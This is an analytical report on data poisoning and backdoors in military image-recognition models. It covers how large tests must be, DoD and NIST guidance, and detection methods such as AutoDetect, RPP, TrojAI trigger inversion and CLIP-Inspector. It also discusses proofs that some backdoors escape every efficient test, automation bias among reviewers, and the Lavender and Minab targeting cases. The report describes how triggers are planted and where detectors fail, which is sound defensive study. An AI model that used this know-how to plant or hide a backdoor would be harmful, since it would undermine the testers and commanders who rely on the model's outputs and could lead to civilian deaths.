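A large test can also miss corruption that has no trigger if the corruption mainly affects unusual conditions. Suppose it causes a model to label 30 percent of cars in haze as tanks, while the rate elsewhere stays at 2 percent. If haze appears in 1 percent of the test images, the overall rate is 2.28 percent. A test with 1,140 cars would include about 11 in haze, and the model would misidentify 3 or 4 of them.

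The remedy is to report the error rate for each important condition separately, with enough objects in each. The number of objects needed grows quickly. A force that wanted 300 cars for every combination of eight directions, four seasons and two sensors would need 19,200 cars. Even if the model made no errors, the force could conclude only that the error rate in any one combination is probably below about 1 percent. Most testers will have to choose the conditions in which an error would be most dangerous or most likely.

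### What official guidance requires

Two US Department of Defense documents address most of this question for military AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, which examines a system under realistic conditions of use. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains advice for the government teams that test systems during development. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no newer guidance on testing AI.

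Neither document sets a confidence level or a minimum sample size. The manual calls for an independent test set that shares no images with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. The test set should include examples unlike those in training and grow to cover the operating conditions "with statistical significance". That phrase means little without a stated difference to detect and a level of power. The manual also tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same data can produce different models, but it doesn't say how many to train.

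The guidebook describes the common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 percent of the data for testing, and calls for a test set that is sufficient in size, coverage and representativeness. Setting aside a fixed percentage doesn't ensure that the test set is large enough. Twenty percent of the TNO collection would be about 490 objects, or roughly 160 per class if the classes were equally common, far short of the 1,140 needed to detect a rise from 2 to 4 percent.

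The requirements on corrupted data are firmer. The manual requires tests of a system's ability to survive attack to include data poisoning, and it requires test plans to account for both accidental and malicious poisoning. The guidebook recommends that testers check the data for wrong labels and signs of poisoning before training. It also notes that, when it was published, there was no official guidance on how to comply with the Pentagon's rules for validating data.

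NIST's recent work is more specific about statistics, but it is voluntary and not written for weapons or surveillance systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models, in January 2026. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims accordingly.

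In July, NIST also announced AITE, a programme that tests AI image-analysis models on data kept hidden from developers. NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives a 95 percent interval with every score, although the only entries so far are for example models. One of these, which recognises public safety incidents in video frames, has an error cost of 0.069 with an interval from 0.031 to 0.104, a roughly threefold range. A military buyer could demand the same kind of interval for the rate at which a model mistakes cars for tanks.

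The Pentagon's manual requires programme managers to define in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Test plans must also state how often developers retrain the model and what testing follows. The guidebook recommends continual monitoring because performance tends to change when the environment or the opponent's behaviour changes. A retrained model needs a new test even if its data seem sound, because the same training procedure can produce models of varying quality and the new one may be among the worse.

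Each retest also needs some images that the developers haven't used to choose between models. Baygin and colleagues warn that a test set becomes part of development once its scores guide such choices, and later scores on it tend to be too good. Collecting and labelling fresh images takes time, and there may not be enough of it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the audit agency of the US Congress, says that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is meant to prioritise speed, and that the office overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI has workforce problems.

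## Can corrupted data or a corrupted model be found before use?

An accuracy test can't reveal a backdoor unless the tester has the trigger, so developers also look for corruption directly, first in the training data and then in the finished model. Several methods do well in published tests, but each detects only certain kinds of corruption, and most need some images or models already known to be clean.

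### Records of where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it, every later change to it, and which models trained on it. Every file needs an entry from the moment it is collected. The record can't be used to tell whether an image is corrupt, but it helps developers limit the damage once someone finds a problem. If a public dataset turns out to contain altered images, for example, a developer with good records can identify every image that came from it and retrain without them, rather than having to suspect the whole collection.

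A provenance record may show who labelled a civilian flatbed as a military truck and when, but not that the label is wrong. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require provenance controls when datasets and models are created, not only when they enter service. The memorandum assumes that some poisoning will still get through, so the aim is to know how far the data can be trusted and what to do if that trust proves misplaced.

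### Checks on labels

The easiest way to find wrong labels is to train a model on the data and have people review the labels to which it assigns the lowest probability. This works best when the errors are scattered. If 3 of 100 flatbeds are labelled "tank", a model that learned from the other 97 will probably classify those three as flatbeds. The method fails if an attacker has mislabelled half the flatbeds, as in the earlier example.

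Real errors are also harder to find than artificial ones. Penquitt and colleagues built a benchmark from the mistakes they found by re-annotating four public datasets, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly relied on simulated errors or small manual checks. Methods that had done well on artificial errors struggled to find the real ones and to avoid false alarms, probably because most real errors were missing boxes and a detector tends to overlook the same objects as the annotators. A developer who tests such a tool by swapping labels at random will therefore overestimate how well it works.

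Full re-annotation finds more errors but takes a lot of work. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators mark possible objects in three rounds and had two people draw each box before anyone judged an object's class. In sample images checked by experts, the share of objects without a box fell from 41.5 to 11.6 percent in KITTI and from 11.1 to 3.8 percent in Cityscapes. Armed forces could rarely devote this much labor to secret radar images.

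### Checks on images

Label checks don't help if an attacker has altered the image and left a plausible label. Liezenga and colleagues developed AutoDetect to find images with an added patch. It works in three steps:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trains on everyday photographs. It learns to rebuild ordinary scenes well but does worse on unusual patterns.
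2. The autoencoder rebuilds a small set of images that someone has checked, 99 of them for the military collection. The software measures the difference between each original and its copy, averages it over small squares, and fits a bell curve to the averages.
3. For each suspect image, the software finds the square with the largest error. If that error lies beyond a chosen percentile of the curve, it flags the image. The team suggests the 95th percentile or higher.

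The team measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | Military vehicles | COCO | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD, designed to locate and remove patches | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, designed to find defects in factory products | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |

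AutoDetect performs only slightly better than PAD on military vehicles, and PAD needs no clean images, so PAD may be the better choice for a developer who has none. PaDiM and similar factory inspection methods are designed for nearly identical images, but photographs of vehicles vary more than that.

The test conditions favoured AutoDetect. The patches were visible, and the squares it examined were the same size as the patches, 25 pixels wide in 320-by-320 images. On COCO, its AUROC fell to 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel patches. Matching the squares to these smaller patches raised the figures to 0.831 and 0.632, but a defender wouldn't know which size to choose. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patches may be too weak to poison a model. Their own poisoning experiment doesn't support this, because attack success didn't rise with patch size.

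The team doesn't expect the method to find alterations other than patches. They also didn't train a detector on the filtered data, so it is unknown how much protection the filter gives.

### How many flagged images are really altered?

Every image in the TNO test appeared twice, once clean and once with a patch, so half the test images were altered. That share affects the developer's workload but not the AUROC. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of altered images and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If the suspicion scores of clean and altered images follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, AutoDetect's figure on COCO. The table shows what the filter would do with 10,000 images.

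| Altered images | Altered and flagged | Clean but flagged | Share of flagged images that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

If 1 percent of the images are altered and the false alarm rate is 10 percent, only about 8 percent of the flagged images are altered. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 percent for half of the flagged images to be altered.

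The filter would still save work, because people would have to examine 1,080 images instead of 10,000. A developer could also delete every flagged image, but that would remove a tenth of the clean images. Since the filter looks for unusual patterns, the deleted images might include many of the few pictures of a rare missile launcher.

Either way, ten altered images would remain. Removing some of the altered images can defeat an attack, but the number an attack needs varied between network designs in Hammoud and Ghanem's experiments, so a developer can't assume that ten is too few. AutoDetect would also be poor at finding a nearly invisible trigger like theirs.

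### A detector with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that it works under stated conditions. *RPP* offers one for finding training images that carry a backdoor trigger. It relies on the fact that a trigger has to work reliably, so adding random noise should change the model's answer less for a triggered image than for an ordinary one.

1. The developer briefly trains a preliminary model on the suspect data.
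2. The software makes three noisy copies of each image. For each copy, it records the largest change in the probability of any class, then averages the three changes to get the image's score.
3. It does the same for 100 images known to be clean and sets a threshold near the bottom of their scores, at about the lowest 5 percent.
4. It flags every suspect image whose score is at or below the threshold.

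The first guarantee concerns detection. The method will flag a triggered image if:

trigger size ≥ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − s) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Trigger size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the strength of the noise. p is the probability the model gives that the triggered image belongs to the attacker's class, and s is an upper limit on that image's score. The chance that the model assigns the image with noise but no trigger to the attacker's class is at most q. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With σ = 1, p = 0.95, s = 0.25 and q = 0.5, the guarantee covers triggers of size 0.52 or more.

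The proof assumes that noise lowers the probability of the attacker's class for an image containing the trigger. The method also needs a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor. In practice, the software has to estimate s from the clean images. The proof describes which triggers the method would catch, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate whether the guarantee covers it, so the proof can't be used to certify that a particular dataset is clean.

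The second guarantee limits false alarms to 5 percent plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean reference images. With 100 images, the limit is about 6 percent, but the measured rates on four image collections ranged from 1.2 to 31.2 percent. An unlucky choice of 100 reference images would rarely push the rate above 12 percent, so the highest rates must have another cause. One possible cause is that the proof treats the reference images and the clean training images as interchangeable, although the preliminary model has trained only on the training images. Models tend to give steadier answers on images they have trained on, which would lower the clean training images' scores and cause extra false alarms.

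In these tests, the method found between 84.5 and 100 percent of the images altered by a standard attack. It was less reliable against an attacker who knew how it worked and used weaker triggers, corrupting 10 percent of the data to compensate. It then found 99.7 percent of the altered images when all classes were equally common, but 46.5 percent when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest. Military collections with a few rare vehicles may be similarly unbalanced. The method does not protect against wrong labels on unaltered images.

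### Training that limits the influence of any one image

A developer can also accept that some corrupted images will get through and limit the effect of each one. One way is to divide the training images into fixed groups, train a separate model on each group, and let the models vote. Each corrupted image can then affect only one model's vote.

Suppose 50 models classify a vehicle by vote, with 35 votes for "truck", 10 for "tank" and 5 for "car". If 12 corrupted images each switched one vote from truck to tank, truck would still win by 23 to 22. A thirteenth could change the result. The developer can therefore guarantee that no set of 12 corrupted images changed this answer, without knowing which images are corrupted or how. This does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

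Splitting the training data gives each model much less to learn from. Dividing the 2,747 MSTAR training images among 50 models would leave each with about 55, or five or six of each vehicle. Zhang and colleagues rejected splitting a training set for a similar reason when they studied altered inputs. The guarantee would also cover far too few corrupted images to protect against an attack like TNO's, which corrupted hundreds.

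Another approach trains a single model and limits how much any one image can change its weights in a training step, usually with some random noise added. This also reduces the effect of each bad image, but it lowers accuracy, and the effects of many bad images can still add up. The noise-resistant training methods described earlier instead try to work out which labels are wrong.

### Defending jointly trained radar models

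Hou and colleagues designed their defence for federated learning, in which the coordinator can't inspect the partners' images. The coordinating server first splits the partners' weight changes into coarse and fine patterns and looks for sharp differences between partners. It then sends out altered training images with realistic radar speckle to teach the partners' models to resist similar alterations. Finally, it gives less weight to partners whose changes and predictions shift abruptly from one round to the next, and can exclude them.

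The main test divided MSTAR unevenly among ten partners. When three of them were malicious, the backdoor succeeded 98.6 percent of the time without a defence, 24.8 percent with the best existing defence in the comparison, and 10.2 percent with the new defence. Accuracy on ordinary images was 88.4 percent with the new defence and 83.5 percent without any. When one partner was malicious, the new defence reduced the backdoor's success rate from 85.2 percent to 2.8 percent.

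These are large improvements, although the published figures don't fully agree. Attack success was about 3 percent, rather than 10.2 percent, in a separate analysis of the defence's settings that also involved three malicious partners. The higher figure is the more cautious one to use.

The method needs an honest server, which may be difficult to arrange among allies who don't fully trust each other. The third measure is based on change between rounds, so it could penalise an honest partner that has just added images from a new region. An attacker who behaves the same way in every round would look stable, so the other two measures would have to stop the attack.

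### Examination of the finished model

A buyer may receive a model without its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in such models. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker has trained it to label anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

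*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's results. Research teams submitted detection software, and independent testers ran it on clean and corrupted models the teams had never seen. Two approaches proved most useful.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for unusual statistical patterns. It is fast and needs no images, but it works best when the developer has a set of similar models known to be clean or corrupted. Its performance fell as models grew larger.

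Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that makes the model assign many different images to the same wrong class. If it finds a change that works unusually well, the model is suspect. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it takes much more computation.

Searching object detectors for backdoors is especially slow because the software has to consider many boxes as well as many pairs of classes. Older tools took about 50 hours per detector, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most promising boxes and on patch-shaped triggers. Its AUROC was 0.951 in one round of tests and 0.926 in a harder round with more varied datasets and network designs. About half of the 594 detectors were corrupted. If only one in a hundred had a backdoor, most alarms could be false.

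False alarms are hard to avoid because clean models also have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass even though nobody corrupted it. In clean object detectors, a search can find patches that change the answer more than half the time. ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often worked only 50 to 70 percent of the time, so success rate alone couldn't distinguish real triggers from the patches found in clean detectors. The tool therefore also examined the detectors' confidence scores.

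The programme's detectors tended to overfit to the models their developers had tuned them on. Many worked on new network designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the model had been trained. In one test on language models, four detectors that scored perfectly on strong backdoors did worse on 12 models with weaker ones, and in the worst case did little better than chance. In another test on language models, weaker backdoors typically reduced detection performance only slightly. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

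Newer tools extend trigger inversion to changes too faint to see. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a company sends its images to a contractor and receives a tuned version of CLIP, a general model that links images with text. Older inversion tools look for a small patch and miss a faint change spread over the whole image. For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for such a change, then checks whether one class is much easier to reach than the others. It needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 1,000 unlabelled images of unrelated things. It returns a verdict, the suspected class and a reconstructed trigger.

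The tool judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods. The 47 correct judgments are less impressive than they appear, because the set apparently consisted of 40 corrupted models and 10 clean ones. Calling every model corrupted would have been right for 40 of the 50.

Its default rule would also never report a backdoor in a detector with TNO's three classes. The rule requires one class's suspicion score to be at least two standard deviations above the average, but with only three scores, none can be more than 1.41 above it. A military user would have to set a different threshold using models known to be clean or corrupted.

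### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, with Michael Kim and others, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test here is one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

Their first result concerns a tester who can submit inputs and read the answers but can't look inside the model. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. If fine details of the input contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. To find such an input, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that this is infeasible, an assumption that much of computer security also relies on.

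The second result covers a tester who also has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple learning methods that begin by drawing random numbers. A dishonest trainer can draw these numbers in a way that creates a backdoor. To tell them from properly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. Nobody has proved the same for an ordinary deep network such as YOLOv10.

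Both proofs assume that the attacker controls the training process, as a dishonest contractor would but someone who slips altered images into a public dataset would not. The proofs also show only that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, so they don't conflict with TrojAI's success in finding more ordinary ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if some treatment makes any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and others later proved that this is possible for certain mathematically simple tasks. In a simple case, the correct rule f always satisfies f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). Suppose a corrupted model follows this rule except on one input in 1,000, and x is an input that triggers the backdoor. The user draws a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r instead of on x, and subtracts the second output from the first.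 If r is drawn so that x + r and r each look completely random, the chance that either output is wrong is at most 2 in 1,000. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result makes an error even less likely.

Nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising tanks, so this proof doesn't provide a treatment for military models. Reese and colleagues nevertheless cite this line of work as evidence that treating models could be practical. TrojAI added tests of such treatments in its later years, and its teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs, and retraining or pruning the model. Some of these methods greatly reduced the success of known attacks while preserving ordinary accuracy. But the final report describes complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

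To test CLIP-Inspector's repair method, Jindal and colleagues retrained corrupted models on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and the correct label. The backdoors' success rate fell below 10 percent, and ordinary accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point. They measured the success rate using the original triggers. A buyer would have only the reconstruction, so they couldn't tell how well the real trigger still worked. The earlier experiments by Chan and colleagues showed that retraining on clean images alone can leave a backdoor working.

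Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, take a broader approach. GARD, which began around 2020, developed defences against both altered inputs and poisoned training data, along with public tools for testing them. It helped fund the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, from which Liezenga and colleagues took their main patch. SABER, launched in 2025, is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions, using physical and electronic methods as well as attacks on the model. Such tests could show whether a printed patch still works when a drone photographs it from the air, which can't be determined from TNO's digital patches or TrojAI's collections of models.

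## What does a classifier's error lead to once it reaches a targeting decision?

Some corrupted models will pass every check, and clean models also make mistakes, so a force has to expect its analysts to see some wrong labels. The harm from these labels depends on how rare real targets are and on whether a second sensor or a human reviewer rules out the false targets before anyone fires.

### Rare targets and false flags

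Suppose a force is looking for missile launchers in a region with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. Its model flags 95 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other vehicles. That makes 95 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flag is right about 49 percent of the time. Even a 1 percent error rate produces this many false flags because ordinary vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1.

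If corrupted training data raise the false flag rate to 2 percent, the model produces 198 false flags along with the same 95 correct ones, so only about 32 percent of its flags are correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

P(launcher | flag) = P(flag | launcher) × P(launcher) / P(flag)

P(flag), the chance that the model flags a vehicle of any kind, is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0194. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher equals the launchers' share of all flags, which is 0.0095 / 0.0194, or 49 percent. That share depends on how common launchers are (the base rate) as well as on the quality of the model.

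The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The clean model is 95 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle, so a flag changes the odds to 95 to 99. Doubling the false flag rate halves the odds after a flag at any base rate, but its effect on the percentage of flagged vehicles that are launchers varies widely with the base rate.

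| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Flags that are right, 1% false flag rate | Flags that are right, 2% false flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 84% |
| 100 | 49% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |

A force also lowers the base rate as it destroys targets. If it destroys 80 of the 100 launchers and keeps searching with the same clean model, only about 16 percent of new flags will be correct. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, relays an Axios report that by July the US commander had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. By that stage, a model that worked well in the first week of a campaign can produce mostly false flags, even if nobody has changed its weights.

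False flags also use up reviewers' time. The clean model produces 194 flags and the corrupted one 293. With ten hours in total, reviewers could spend about three minutes on each of the clean model's flags, but only about two on each of the corrupted model's.

### When two sensors share a fault

Suppose the force adds a radar whose model, like the corrupted camera model, finds 95 percent of launchers and falsely flags 2 percent of other vehicles. Reviewers now see only the vehicles that both models flag. If the two models' errors are independent, both will flag about 90 launchers (0.95 × 0.95 × 100) and 4 other vehicles (0.02 × 0.02 × 9,900). About 96 percent of these vehicles are launchers, up from 32 percent with the camera alone, but the force misses five more launchers.

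Now suppose both training sets took their labels from the same faulty list, which names one type of civilian flatbed as a launcher. The region has 99 of these flatbeds, and both models flag every one. Each model also flags 99 of the other 9,801 ordinary vehicles, so its false flag rate is still 2 percent. These other errors are independent and coincide on about one vehicle. Both models therefore flag the same 90 launchers and 100 other vehicles, and only 47 percent of the joint flags are right. A tester who measured each model separately would see no difference from the first case.

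Even a weak correlation between two models' errors can make joint false flags much more common. If each model wrongly flags ordinary vehicles at rate p, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both flag the same ordinary vehicle is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 2 percent, a correlation of 0.05 raises the number of joint false flags from 4 to about 14 per 10,000 ordinary vehicles. Testers can detect this correlation only by running both models on the same vehicles and counting how often both are wrong.

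Shared labels can cause classifiers to make the same error together. So can a decoy with a convincing shape and a metal frame, which can fool a camera and a radar at once. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) raise a similar concern about whole staffs, arguing that commands which all rely on similar AI lose the variety of judgement they need to recognise deception and surprise. If three headquarters run copies of one model, their agreement about what a vehicle is provides little more evidence than one headquarters' judgement would.

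### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A human reviewer, like a second sensor, can catch a model's mistakes only if the reviewer doesn't tend to make the same ones. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, leads reviewers to repeat the model's mistakes.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task that required watching gauges and responding to certain events. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though they had been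 told that the gauges were reliable.

Trained specialists show the effect too, not just students in a simulator, who may be careless. In an experiment Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
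|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This task is closer to an analyst's work, because a specialist looks at an image that already has a label. The figures compare results with right and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. An armed force that tests its analysts only on correct labels would therefore learn little about how well they catch errors.

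Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests that a short introductory course could make new operators trust AI more without improving their judgement.

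Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. This range is a poor planning figure for a targeting cell because the radiologists' results changed so much with experience.

If reviewers reject nine in ten of the clean model's 99 false flags, they let through about 10. If corruption doubles the false flags to 198 and hurried reviewers reject only half, they let through 99, about ten times as many. Corruption accounts for a factor of two and haste for a factor of five, though the extra flags may have caused some of the haste.

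A reviewer needs both time and evidence beyond the image the model classified. A person who sees only a cropped image in which a flatbed truck resembles a launcher may make the same mistake as the model. Records of where the vehicle has been, or an older photograph of the site, can give the reviewer a reason to disagree with the model's classification.

### What Lavender's 10 percent measured

The most widely quoted error rate for a military AI system comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article on Israel's Lavender system in the magazines +972 and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used personal data, such as patterns of communication, to rate how likely a resident of Gaza was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people.

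According to these sources, the army checked a random sample of several hundred of the marked people by hand, found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, and then approved the system for wide use. The other 10 percent were wrongly marked. This figure is a share of the marked people, so it corresponds to the 51 percent of false flags in the launcher example, not to the 1 percent of ordinary vehicles flagged. If that rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. Gaza had over two million residents, so those 3,700 would be less than 0.2 percent of the people who weren't members. Both percentages would be correct, but a reader who saw only the second would think the system nearly perfect.

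With a sample of 300 people, the 95 percent interval around 10 percent would run from about 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people out of 37,000. The list also grew and shrank as officers changed the threshold for counting someone as an operative, and a lower threshold would normally bring in more mistakes. The 10 percent figure doesn't measure how many members the system missed, whether a marked person was a lawful target, or how many others died in the strikes. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

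The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to *The Guardian*. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It gave no error rate, so the 10 percent figure still comes only from anonymous insiders, and no outsider has been able to check it.

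A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among its training examples. The source thought this made the system more likely to select civilians. If so, the developers' own definition caused the errors without any interference from an opponent.

### The strike on the school in Minab

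On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ, but all exceed 150, and most of those killed were children. Livingstone reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter.

The fullest press account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which draws on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises it. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base, but US databases still listed the compound as a military site. A 2018 satellite image showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to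 the main targeting database. In 2026, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

Officials told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. The teams meant to reduce civilian harm could have reviewed the site before the launch, but none did, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The pace of the opening assault, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, also left less time to confirm them.

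Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated target intelligence. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the story, but O'Connor also lists ignored warnings among the causes in press reports that cite US officials.

The Pentagon has published no findings. In March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, cited an unnamed official who said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. An official quoted by the television station KEYT said that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that the later delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian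 Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report until after the November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, that it was still unreleased.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

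Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that AI could well have caught both. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target.

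These accounts conflict less than their headlines make it seem, since all of them start from an outdated record that people had failed to correct. Software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it was never built to make. Both sides may also prefer to shift the blame, officials to the contractor's tool and the contractor to the government's data. The changes since then lend some support to Albergotti's sources. Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

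None of these accounts describes an image model mislabelling the school or mentions poisoned training data. The fault was an outdated database entry about a single site. Minab does show that bad data can contribute to a catastrophe without an attacker. As in the example of the two sensors, the software's recommendation and the human approval both appear to have relied on the same old record, so their agreement with it would not have been independent confirmation. The analyst's notes, the school's website and Google Maps contained independent evidence, but it never reached the people who approved the strike.

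### Does human approval contain the risk?

The case for human control rests on earlier reviews and stated policy as well as the final approval of a strike. Albergotti's sources describe a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise and human reviewers check again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Military experts told him that a site identified as a school would have come off the list. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither the military nor Palantir has signalled that it wants to remove people from the decision. On this view, a classifier's output is one input among many, and trained people will usually catch its errors.

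Critics answer that approval can become a formality. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that small design flaws can have outsized effects when machines do most of the work of combining it. Feldstein was also one of five witnesses at a hearing that members of Congress held on 16 September 2026, announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The other four came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. None of the five represented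 the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing presented one side of the argument much more fully than the other.

Some critics of current practice still see military value in the technology. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that there is a serious case for autonomy because AI can process information at a scale no human team can match, but warns that its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, with allied governments agreeing in advance which judgements must stay human. Summers points to British practice, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise, a question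 that a more accurate classifier does little to answer.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, a force can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

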